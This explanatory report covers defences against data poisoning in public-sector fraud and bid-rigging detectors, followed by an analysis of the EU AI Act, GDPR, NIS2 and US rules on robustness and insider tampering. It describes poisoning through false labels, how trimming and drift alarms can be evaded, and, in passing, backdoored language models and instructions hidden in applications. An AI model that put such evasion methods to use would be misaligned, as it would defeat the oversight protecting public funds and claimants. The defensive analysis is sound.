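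The TRIM defense was tested on data from health care, loans and real estate. In the medical example, an attack changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 75% of patients, by an average of 93%. With TRIM, the models' squared error stayed within 1% of its level without poisoning. Older statistical methods designed for accidental outliers did much worse, because an attacker can choose false records that resemble genuine ones.

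But these experiments covered only attacks meant to make the model worse overall. The bribed inspector wants the model to miss rigging in one region, and trimming could backfire in that case. After the bribe, the region's files contain 54 "clean" verdicts and six "rigged" ones. A model that relies on the region as an indicator predicts a 10% chance of rigging there. The false "clean" verdicts fit that prediction well and the six honest "rigged" verdicts fit it worst, so trimming would discard those six first. If the model ignores the region and judges contracts by their bids and deadlines, the false verdicts are more likely to stand out, because similar contracts elsewhere are labeled "rigged".

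Trimming also removes valid evidence when nobody has attacked. Discarding the 24 worst-fitting labels would remove 8% of the year's evidence, and some of those files may be the first examples of a new kind of fraud. A second auditor could recheck the 24 files instead, which would use at most 8% of the year's audit capacity and lose no genuine labels.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of any one training record. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new case. A false record affects only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

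Suppose the authority trains ten models, each on a separate 30 of its 300 labels, and they vote 8–2 to flag the road contract. Two false labels could switch two votes, but the models would still flag the contract 6–4. A third could produce a 5–5 tie. If the authority treats a tie as a failure, the 8–2 result is guaranteed to withstand only two false labels, and even a unanimous result only four.

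The guarantee against two false labels also requires the authority to assign contracts to parts without using their labels. If the assignment depends on the label, changing a label can move a record from one part to another. One false label could then change two votes, and the 8–2 result would be safe against only one false label.

Splitting the training data into more parts allows stronger guarantees but gives each model less data. To withstand the inspector's 24 false labels, the authority would need at least 49 parts and a unanimous vote. Each model would then train on about six contracts, two or three of them rigged, and would probably be useless.

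Levine and Feizi found the same trade-off with far more data. On 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, 1,200 models together were 96% accurate, although each alone was only 77% accurate. At least half of the test pictures were safe against 448 added or removed records. On 50,000 small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, 50 models together were 70% accurate, and at least half of the test pictures were safe against nine added or removed records. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of records fell to five, because the individual models had become so poor.

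A second version of the method, designed only for false labels, trains each model on all the records but gives it the labels for only one part. On the same photographs, it was 89% accurate with 1,000 parts, and its classifications of at least half of them could withstand 392 false labels. An authority with 9,700 unaudited contracts could include them all in training, but the method assumes that everything except the labels is trustworthy. Officials who enter false bid counts would break that assumption.

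An authority could also divide the files by auditor instead of at random. If ten auditors write 30 verdicts each and each auditor's files form one part, a corrupt auditor can change only one vote, no matter how many verdicts they falsify. The 8–2 result would then withstand two corrupt auditors. This follows from the logic of the guarantee, but the method needs testing on real audit data. If one auditor handles a whole region, for example, the other nine models will be trained on no files from that region.

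Later work has improved the method without removing its need for data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, in a pattern that allows stronger guarantees. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors whose trigger works only if the attacker has poisoned training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if an unproven conjecture holds, voting with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A better voting scheme is therefore unlikely to make up for an authority's shortage of labels.

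Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, give up the formal guarantee in order to use fewer models. They estimate how likely each record is to be poisoned and use this to decide which model trains on it. They keep suspicious records instead of deleting them, because filters can remove honest ones by mistake. Their setting, with tabular data and an attacker who flips labels to reduce recall, is closer to procurement than image classification is. They report more robustness than earlier voting methods, even with a moderate number of models, but only if the training set is already robust enough. The training data of an authority that has relied on one corrupt inspector for years may not meet that condition.

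All these guarantees concern whether the answer changes, and an unchanged answer can still be wrong. For example, if the models vote 8–2 that a rigged contract is clean, two false labels can't change that result either.

### Checking the records

Provenance checks can catch an old verdict that somebody rewrote before retraining, especially if the authority keeps a hash-chained log. They don't catch a bribed inspector who enters a false verdict on time and under their own name. They also raise false alarms where offices use outdated software. If 3% of 10,000 honest records lack a valid signature, staff must review 300, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each.

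Comparing records with independent registers can catch some that are authentic but false. Suppose every bidder for a road contract must provide a bank guarantee. If the purchasing office records three bids but the banks issued only one guarantee, two of the bids are probably invented. The check would miss cover bids from colluding firms, because those firms would have real guarantees.

Much of the effort in such comparisons goes into names that don't match. In *The payment heterogeneity index*, Christodoulides (2026) reports that software reduced 1,911 supplier names in the payment records of York's city council, in England, to 1,896 suppliers by merging spelling variants. Staff need to check uncertain matches, because a missed match can raise a false alarm and a wrong one can hide a real discrepancy.

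Christodoulides used those payments to test an index that needs no fraud labels. It gives a high score to suppliers whose payments fall into widely separated groups, are lopsided or include extreme amounts. It flagged about 12 suppliers for human review, or 0.6% of the total. Because the index doesn't learn from inspectors' verdicts, a bribed inspector can't corrupt it, so it is a useful cross-check on a model that does. But it covered only the 119 suppliers with at least 50 payments in six months, so it would miss a construction firm that wins three large contracts a year. Christodoulides also did not test whether suppliers could lower their scores by changing how they bill. Unusual payments may have innocent explanations, so the index can't replace an audit, though it can suggest which files to read.

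### Planted cases and drift alarms

The authority can test the live system by running planted cases through it to see whether it flags them. A planted case is a test contract that the authority knows to be suspicious, such as an altered copy of a contract from an old court case. This test can reveal a poisoned model, a raised threshold or a broken data feed.

A fairly small number of planted cases can be enough to detect a large drop in recall. Suppose the system should flag 60% of such cases. The authority plants 20 that resemble contracts from the bribed inspector's region, and investigates if the system flags six or fewer. A system that was working properly would fail this test less than 1% of the time. If recall for such contracts had dropped to 12%, the system would pass less than 1% of the time. The test would usually miss a drop from 60% to 50%.

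Planted cases won't reveal an exclusion list that protects one real firm unless one of the cases uses that firm's name. The audit office should create the cases and keep the record of them, because they must stay secret, like the fixed set of old tenders used to test a supplier's model. Somebody must then remove them before they reach the training data or the published statistics, and stop most of them before an auditor spends weeks investigating a fictitious contract.

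Drift alarms warn staff when a figure, such as the share of single bids in an office or the number of flags in a region, moves outside its usual range. In the bribed inspector's region, flags fell from 60 a year to 12. Chance would rarely push the number below 40, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off. Alarms can also catch sudden waves of evasion or false bid counts, but legitimate changes, such as a new law that gives firms more time to bid, can set them off too.

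A patient attacker could avoid an alarm that only compares each year with the last. If the number of flags fell by 15% a year, it would drop from 60 to 27 in five years without any single fall looking remarkable. The authority should also compare the figures with a fixed earlier period. This doesn't help if the manipulation had already started in that period, or if an office has so few flags that a year without any is normal.

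The number of false alarms depends on how many figures the authority watches. If it tracks ten figures in each of ten regions every month, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its alert threshold by chance, it can expect one false alarm a month. At two days per investigation, that comes to 24 working days a year.

### Retraining, rollback and manual work

An authority can reduce the risk of poisoning by waiting before it trains on new labels. During a six-month delay, different auditors can recheck a sample of the labels. The authority can then compare the retrained model's flags with the old model's. If the new model flags 12 contracts in a region where the old one flagged 60, it should not go live until somebody has explained the difference. The comparison would not reveal poisoning that had already affected the old model.

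The delay gives firms more time to exploit the old model's weaknesses. If an updated model's recall would be ten percentage points higher, waiting half a year means missing about ten more contracts. The wait may be worth it to avoid a regional blind spot, but probably not if the authority does nothing with the time. A bank that loses money to new frauds every week has more reason to update quickly.

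Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model after discovering a problem. It works against a malicious update or recently poisoned labels, but only if the authority has kept the old model together with its data, thresholds and exclusion lists. If the poisoning began before the oldest saved version, no saved version is clean, and the authority has to remove the suspect labels and retrain. To do that, it needs a record of who wrote each label.

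After going back to the older model, the authority also has to rescore the contracts that the bad model didn't flag and audit the ones it should have flagged. In the bribed inspector's region, that could mean 48 extra audits, or 16% of a year's capacity. The older model may also raise more false alarms or miss newer methods of bid rigging.

If no trustworthy version of the model exists, staff need a way to choose audits without it. The authority normally audits 25 contracts a month and finds about ten that are rigged. If staff chose all 25 at random, they would find one every two months. They might do better with a simple written list of warning signs. If 15% of the contracts they chose this way were rigged, they would find almost four a month.

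A weak manual procedure would give an attacker a reason to sabotage the system openly, because a firm may benefit as much from a shutdown as from a low score. The authority can prepare by having staff choose a few audits by hand every year, which keeps them in practice and shows how well the written list works. If they chose 15 of the 300 this way and 15% of those were rigged, the authority would make about four fewer detections a year.

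## When the EU AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity

The EU AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements apply to high-risk systems, and a system's classification depends on its purpose, not on how easily somebody could manipulate it or how much public money is at stake. From December 2027, a benefits agency in the EU that introduces a new fraud detector will be legally required to protect it against data poisoning, but a procurement body that screens contracts for bid rigging probably won't be.

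The Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its rules apply later. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in which Article 15 has five paragraphs. The article's duties concern design and development, so they fall on the provider, which is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system. An authority that builds and uses its own detector is both provider and deployer.

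Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no numerical threshold. Under Article 8, the provider must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. A precision of 40% may be appropriate for choosing which files an auditor reads first, but it would be hard to defend in a system that stops people's benefits automatically.

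Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Providers can choose the metric, so they could declare only overall accuracy, which is a poor measure when corruption is rare. Article 13 is more helpful to buyers because it requires the instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

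Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. One example is a broken data feed that makes every firm appear to have no shared directors. Backup plans, such as a written list of warning signs for choosing audits by hand, can help meet this requirement.

The same paragraph requires the provider of a system that continues to learn after it goes into service to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's future inputs. But if an authority retrains its model only once a year, the provider could argue that each model is a new version rather than a system that continues to learn. The wording is unclear on this point. It would be prudent to assume that the duty applies, because the loop does the same damage in either case.

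Paragraph 5 deals with attacks. The measures against them must include, where appropriate, protection against:

- data poisoning, such as false verdicts in the training data
- model poisoning, which tampers with a pre-trained component, such as a bought-in language model with a backdoor
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as an instruction hidden in an application
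- confidentiality attacks, which would presumably include reconstructing a secret scoring rule by testing one draft after another
- model flaws

Cover bids fit this list less well, because the deception takes place before anybody enters any data.

Providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, but the Act does not specify how well the measures have to work. A provider could install a filter for unusual labels and still sell a system that one bribed inspector can stop from detecting fraud across a whole region. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say earlier research had largely neglected.

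Most of the systems discussed here can go into use without an outside body checking that they comply. Among the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A benefits agency that builds its own detector will therefore itself judge whether the detector meets Article 15.

### Four systems and their classification

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III of the Act. That list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Two of its points matter most for corruption and fraud:

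- Point 5(a) covers systems with which public authorities evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- Point 6 covers certain uses by law enforcement authorities. They include assessing the risk that a person will offend (6(d)) and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes (6(e)).

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or behaviour.

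| System | Main provisions | Likely result | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement body scores contracts or firms | Points 5 and 6 don't fit; recital 42 | Not high-risk | Sole traders; work for a prosecutor; scores for named officials |
| Prosecutor profiles officials | Points 6(d) and 6(e); recital 42 | High-risk, and in some cases illegal | How much evidence besides the profile makes the system legal |
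| Tax authority or financial intelligence unit does administrative analysis | Recital 59 | Not high-risk under point 6 | Systems that also serve criminal cases; penalties severe enough to count as criminal |
| Benefits agency decides to reclaim payments | Point 5(a); recital 58 | High-risk | Which payments count as essential benefits |

The procurement body is not covered because these uses concern natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The European Commission considers a system outside their scope if its only purpose is to assess companies. This is consistent with Recital 42, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, which states that the Act's ban on certain predictions of crime does not affect tools that use suspicious transactions to estimate the likelihood of fraud by firms. A model that scores municipalities by their budgets, like the one Ash and colleagues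 trained on Brazilian audits, would probably fall outside Annex III as well.

The Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity, but one of its examples places a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business outside the rules if the system uses only business data. The two passages are hard to reconcile, but a procurement body may not need to reconcile them, because a public contract is not a welfare benefit and the body is not normally a law enforcement authority.

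The answer could change if a prosecutor asked the body to score particular people for a criminal case, because point 6 also covers work on behalf of law enforcement. Screening tenders on its own initiative and reporting the suspicious ones would probably not count as such work. The draft gives a similar example of an accounting firm, which acts on its own behalf when it looks for money laundering to meet its legal duty.

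A system that scores named purchasing officers is more likely to count as high-risk, because point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A European version of Brazil's MARA, which scores individual civil servants, could easily fall under this point.

A procurement body whose model falls outside Annex III can still write the requirements of Article 15 into its contract with the model's supplier. It has good reason to, because cartels have as much to gain from manipulating its model as benefit fraudsters have from manipulating a benefits agency's model.

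### Prosecutors, tax offices and benefits agencies

Prosecutors count as law enforcement authorities. The European Commission includes in this category the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which handles crimes against the EU's financial interests. A prosecutor's system that profiles officials to find suspects is high-risk.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A prosecutor who has already found a suspicious payment can use a system to help assess an official's involvement. Ranking every official in the country by predicted corruption, with no facts that connect any of them to a crime, could break the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a ranking that uses a few weak red flags from each official's past tenders.

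Recital 59 excludes systems specifically intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category. It also excludes systems for administrative analysis by financial intelligence units, which examine reports of suspicious transactions. A system used to select tax returns for routine audits can therefore fall outside point 6 even if it profiles individual taxpayers. Profiling rules out an exemption for a system already listed in Annex III, but it does not add an unlisted system to the list.

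This exclusion depends on how the authority intends to use the system. Under the draft guidelines, a customs system that is also used to detect criminal offences is high-risk if it matches one of the uses in point 6. A tax office that uses one model for both routine audits and criminal investigations should expect the same treatment. A government's decision to call an offence administrative doesn't settle whether it is criminal. Courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, so they might treat an offence as criminal if it carries a heavy tax surcharge.

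The benefits agency's system is the most clearly covered, because point 5(a) names decisions to reclaim benefits. The Commission also applies this point to systems that only flag applications for possible fraud. A flag can delay or suspend a payment even if a caseworker investigates it. The exception in point 5(b) for detecting financial fraud doesn't exempt the agency, because it concerns credit scores.

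Recital 58 describes essential benefits as those people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. The Commission's examples include sickness, unemployment and housing benefits, but tax remission doesn't count, even if it helps the recipient financially. Different legal requirements could therefore apply to two nearly identical fraud detectors if one checks housing benefit and the other checks tax remission.

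### When a listed system can escape

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The system must do one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
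4. prepare for an assessment

The provider decides whether the system qualifies for the exemption, and must document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so one that scores individual claimants for fraud will rarely be exempt.

The European Commission also reads the exemptions narrowly in other respects. It treats scoring or ranking cases as more than a narrow procedural task, and a recommendation on a specific case as more than preparation. Adding a final human decision does not make a system low-risk, and splitting it into several harmless-looking modules does not either if their combined output influences the decision.

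Software that only finds duplicate attachments in benefit files could qualify for the exemption, because recital 53 mentions duplicate detection as a procedural task. But it would not qualify if its results were used in a fraud score that influenced decisions about claimants.

The exemption for patterns in past decisions could help an agency find bribed caseworkers. The Commission would exempt a system that looks for unusual eligibility decisions after officials have made them, as long as it does not propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate staff. Evaluating individual caseworkers would be profiling, and the agency would lose the exemption. It may therefore be simpler for the software to look for unusual decisions and for people to find out who made them.

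### When the attacker is authorised

Paragraph 5 of Article 15 opens with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This is a good description of a hacker, but it fits many of the people who could mislead a benefits agency less well:

| Person | A third party? | Unauthorised? | Exploits a vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if a password alone is enough to get in |
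| Applicant who hides an instruction in a document | Yes | May submit documents, but not instruct the model | Yes |
| Employer who reports a false wage | Yes | May report wages, but not false ones | Doubtful |
| Caseworker who takes a bribe to record a fraudulent claim as genuine | Probably not | May record verdicts, but not false ones | Arguably, if the model trusts every label |
| Administrator who exempts a relative from checks | Probably not | May change settings, but not for this purpose | Doubtful |

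On a narrow reading, the duty does not cover the caseworker or the administrator, because they work for the deployer and so aren't third parties in the ordinary sense. The AI Act doesn't define "third party", but EU data-protection law defines it in much the same sense, excluding staff authorised to process the data.

The rest of paragraph 5 supports a broader reading. The sentence on data poisoning refers to attacks that try to manipulate the training data, without limiting who carries them out. Permission to enter data can also have limits, since an agency authorises its caseworkers to record what they found, not what somebody paid them to write. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" rather than "unauthorised" third parties, which suggests that intention matters more than authorisation, although it still refers to third parties.

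The broader reading is fairly convincing for the employer, who is clearly outside the agency, and for false labels, which are data poisoning in the ordinary technical sense. It is least convincing for the administrator, who changes the system without attacking its data or its model. No court has had to decide the question, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

### How far other provisions cover insiders

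Paragraph 4 of Article 15 helps somewhat, because its duty doesn't depend on who caused the problem. If a caseworker enters an income of €900 and the tax records show €2,400, the system has to handle the inconsistency whether or not the caseworker lied. But deliberate falsification doesn't fit well under a provision about errors and faults, and a false entry that agrees with every other record creates no inconsistency.

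Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process that includes evaluating the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". False entries by officials are easy to foresee after cases like India's attendance app. However, Article 9 has three weaknesses as protection against insiders.

- It concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If false data make an agency reclaim money from innocent people, their rights are at stake. If a bribe hides a fraudulent claim, the public loses money, but it is less clear that anybody's rights suffer.
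- It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider can build in a second approval for changes to settings. It can't change who pays the auditors, as the reform in Gujarat did.
- Read literally, providers have to evaluate the risks of misuse, but the duty to adopt measures refers only to risks identified when people use the system as intended. A court might well reject such a literal reading, since it would make the evaluation rather pointless.

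Article 9 also requires providers to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. A provider could set a minimum recall that the system must reach in every region after testers have planted 24 false labels, as in the earlier example. But the article doesn't require such a demanding test.

Article 10 is the most useful provision against false verdicts from bribed caseworkers, because its data requirements apply whether a hacker or a caseworker introduced the error. Providers must have suitable practices for the origin and labelling of data, and for their assumptions about what the data measure. The data sets must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

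A provider that receives 300 labels from an agency may have no way to tell which 24 are false, and could plausibly say that it did its best. Rechecking a random sample would make that claim much stronger. Article 10 also covers only data for training, validation and testing, so it does not apply to a false income figure in a live case.

Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. It does not expressly require tamper-evident logs or an outside custodian. It specifies that the log must identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification. A provider might therefore claim to comply even if its log doesn't show which administrator exempted a relative. This gap is serious because Article 10 would not help either if the administrator did not change the training data.

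Article 26, which the Omnibus did not amend, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Corruption cases often take much longer. In the Jiangshan affair, the sentence came about five years after the purchase. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months could have none left for investigators.

Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control the data. It doesn't require the data to be true. A reported income of €900 is relevant to a benefit claim and may be typical of claimants, even if this claimant earns €2,400. If the employer supplies the figure, the agency can also say that it has little control over it.

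Combining several articles is more promising. A provider that identifies false incomes as a risk under Article 9 can write instructions for use that require the agency to compare incomes with tax records. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to follow those instructions, so an agency that skipped the comparison would breach its own duty, even if every caseworker had permission to enter the data. This works less well when the agency is also the provider, because it writes its own instructions and can leave out requirements it finds inconvenient.

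### Dates and existing systems

The high-risk rules apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were not ready in time. The ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling was not delayed and has applied since February 2025.

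High-risk systems already in service on 2 December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits agency that puts a detector into service in November 2027 and does not change its design therefore has until August 2030 to comply, while a detector put into service in January 2028 must comply from the first day. This gives agencies an incentive to launch early, which could leave weakly protected systems in use for almost three years.

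It is less certain whether retraining ends this grace period. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the same model with an extra year of cases might not qualify, but replacing a simple scoring formula with a language model probably would. New labels can poison a model even if its design has not changed, so an agency shouldn't wait until 2030 to check them.

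### Guidelines and standards

The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months later than originally expected. It extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a page from a compliance vendor. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), from a law firm, reported that there was no formal timetable, but it gave the original consultation deadline, so it was probably written before the extension. The classification table is based partly on the draft, so its answers could change with the final text.

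Even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Those further guidelines would be a good place to explain whether "unauthorised third parties" can include a caseworker who abuses a valid account.

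Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 15 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment, began on 7 May 2026, and it is listed as not harmonised, according to the catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026) from CEN, a European standards organisation. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 15 July.

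The draft standard covers the same attacks as Article 15 and is meant to provide objective criteria for technical solutions, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the standard addresses cybersecurity specific to AI rather than conventional cybersecurity. It may therefore help more against poisoned labels than against an administrator with too many access rights.

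A separate draft on logs entered the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). If that date holds, providers will have about six months to adapt before the high-risk rules apply.

Some providers may not need the cybersecurity standard. The Omnibus confirms that a system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets that law's conditions. The provider still has to meet the requirements for accuracy and robustness, including those on feedback loops.

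## Data-protection and cybersecurity duties outside the AI Act

A benefits agency that stores the false €900 income from the earlier example may comply with the AI Act but still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which requires such data to be accurate. The GDPR applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it also covers procurement screens that the AI Act does not, if they use personal data. Cybersecurity laws cover some of what neither law covers, and the United States has its own rules for federal agencies.

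### Accuracy and security under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR requires the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. If an agency has access to tax records, comparing them with the incomes employers report would very likely be a reasonable step. If an employer had given the tax office the same false figure, the agency would probably have done enough to meet this duty.

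The accuracy of a risk score is harder to judge than that of an income because a score is only an estimate. Suppose the 300 contracts that the authority flags in a year belong to 300 sole traders, of whom 180 are innocent. If the authority records all 300 traders as "corrupt", its file contains 180 false statements, which it has to correct. Recording them as "selected for audit" would be accurate.

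According to *Data Protection Principles*, published by Malta's data-protection regulator (IDPC), the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance. An authority that cannot show who changed a label would therefore have difficulty doing so, even if every label were correct.

*Article 32 Security of processing* of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of their cost and the state of the art. Its aims include the integrity and resilience of systems. The duty covers protecting labels from tampering when they are personal data, although the article doesn't mention data poisoning.

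Article 32 also fits insiders better than the AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties". According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the risks it lists include alteration, and the controller must take steps to ensure that staff process data only on the controller's instructions. A caseworker who takes a bribe to record a false verdict is not following the agency's instructions, and neither is an administrator who exempts a relative from checks. Because the agency's duty is to take appropriate steps, it isn't automatically liable for every bribed employee.

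### Records about companies

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so it does not cover a file that contains nothing but a limited company's bids, prices and label. The Law Enforcement Directive, the parallel law for police and prosecutors, would also not cover it. Somebody could poison such a file to protect a cartel without breaching either law.

Most real files, though, name directors, sole traders and the officials who ran the tender. A label may also be personal data about the auditor who wrote it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script can be personal data of both the candidate and the examiner, and an auditor's verdict on a contract is quite similar. But this would protect only the auditor's interests and would not give the company a right to an accurate score.

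An authority could avoid some of these duties by removing all names from the training set. This may improve privacy, but tampering would be harder to trace if the authority also discarded its record of who wrote each label.

### Logs and controls for police and prosecutors

*Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead of the GDPR when a competent authority processes personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Member states must write its duties into national law. A tax office that selects returns for routine audits normally stays under the GDPR, while a prosecutor who profiles suspects comes under the directive.

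Article 25 requires logs of at least collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. This goes further than the AI Act's general logging rule. Logs of consultation and disclosure must show the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who was responsible. The article doesn't require these details for alteration, even though that is the operation that matters most for poisoned labels.

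Article 29 partly fills the gap. One of its security aims, input control, is to let the authority establish later who entered which personal data and when. Another is to prevent unauthorised changes to stored data. An authority pursuing both aims would record the old label, the new label and the account that made the change. But neither control would stop an authorised inspector from entering a false verdict at the expected time.

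Member states could give some older systems extra time to meet the logging rule, in exceptional cases until 6 May 2026. That date has passed, so a prosecutor can no longer cite a database's age as a reason for not keeping the required logs. The directive is under review, and the Council of the EU's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review of the LED* (2025) sets out the member states' joint position, but the existing duties still apply during the review.

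Article 7 also requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. In a monitoring system's training set, a court's conviction and an inspector's suspicion should therefore not both be labelled "corrupt".

### NIS2 and its exclusions

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, protects network and information systems, whatever data they hold. Depending on who runs the system, it can therefore cover files that contain only company data, which data-protection law leaves out.

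NIS2 applies to central government bodies and some regional ones. Member states may extend it to local bodies, according to *Chapter I*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the directive's opening articles. Two towns in different countries could therefore have different duties even if they use the same fraud detector.

The definition of a public administration entity excludes parliaments, central banks and the judiciary. It also requires that the entity have the power to make decisions that affect people's or firms' rights in the cross-border movement of persons, goods, services or capital. A procurement regulator that can bar a foreign bidder would probably qualify. An audit office that only publishes findings may not, and a court of auditors could be excluded as part of the judiciary.

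NIS2 also excludes public bodies that carry out law enforcement, according to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, another law firm. The recitals in the Official Journal (European Union, 2022) limit this exclusion to bodies whose activities are *predominantly* in law enforcement or security. Having regulatory powers doesn't make a body law enforcement. A prosecutor's office would therefore be excluded, but a competition authority that screens bids should not be excluded merely because some of its cases end up with a prosecutor.

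Excluding prosecutors from NIS2 may be defensible for national security cases, but it is hard to justify for corruption cases, where a prosecutor's database is at least as attractive to attackers as a regulator's. An excluded prosecutor must still protect personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive. Neither law protects files that contain only company data, so any such duty has to come from national law.

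Bodies within NIS2 have two main duties:

- Article 21 requires measures proportionate to the risk. They include incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, access control and "human resources security", so the list covers both suppliers and staff.
- Article 23 requires reports of significant incidents. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the body becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that notification.

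Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the body, or considerable damage to others. A hidden change to training labels clearly affects integrity, although NIS2 was not written with such labels in mind.

### The EU's own institutions

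Regulation 2023/2841 governs cybersecurity at the EU's institutions, which are outside the scope of both NIS2 and the Law Enforcement Directive. It has been in force since 7 January 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. EUbusiness reports that each institution must set up an internal framework for managing cybersecurity risks and that a joint board monitors how they do it.

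The regulation also covers OLAF, the EU office that investigates fraud against the EU budget. OLAF investigates independently but is formally part of the European Commission, so it falls under the Commission's framework. It reports significant incidents to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' shared cybersecurity service, on the same timetable as in NIS2 (24 hours, 72 hours and a month). Systems that handle EU classified information are mostly outside the regulation.

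For personal data, OLAF follows Regulation 2018/1725, which is similar to the GDPR, and answers to the European Data Protection Supervisor. An OLAF investigator must therefore report altered company files, while a national prosecutor may not have to.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The main American statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). It requires the head of each federal agency to protect information against unauthorised access, modification and destruction, in proportion to the potential harm. This includes information that contractors hold for the agency. Unlike the GDPR, FISMA protects information about companies as well as people, so agencies must also protect a table of bids from poisoning.

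Agencies can fail to protect data even when the law requires it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax rated the security programme of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) "not effective" in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*. Six of seven sampled systems had critical vulnerabilities that the IRS hadn't fixed within 30 days. The inspector general warned of "undetected use, modification, or disclosure" of taxpayer data.

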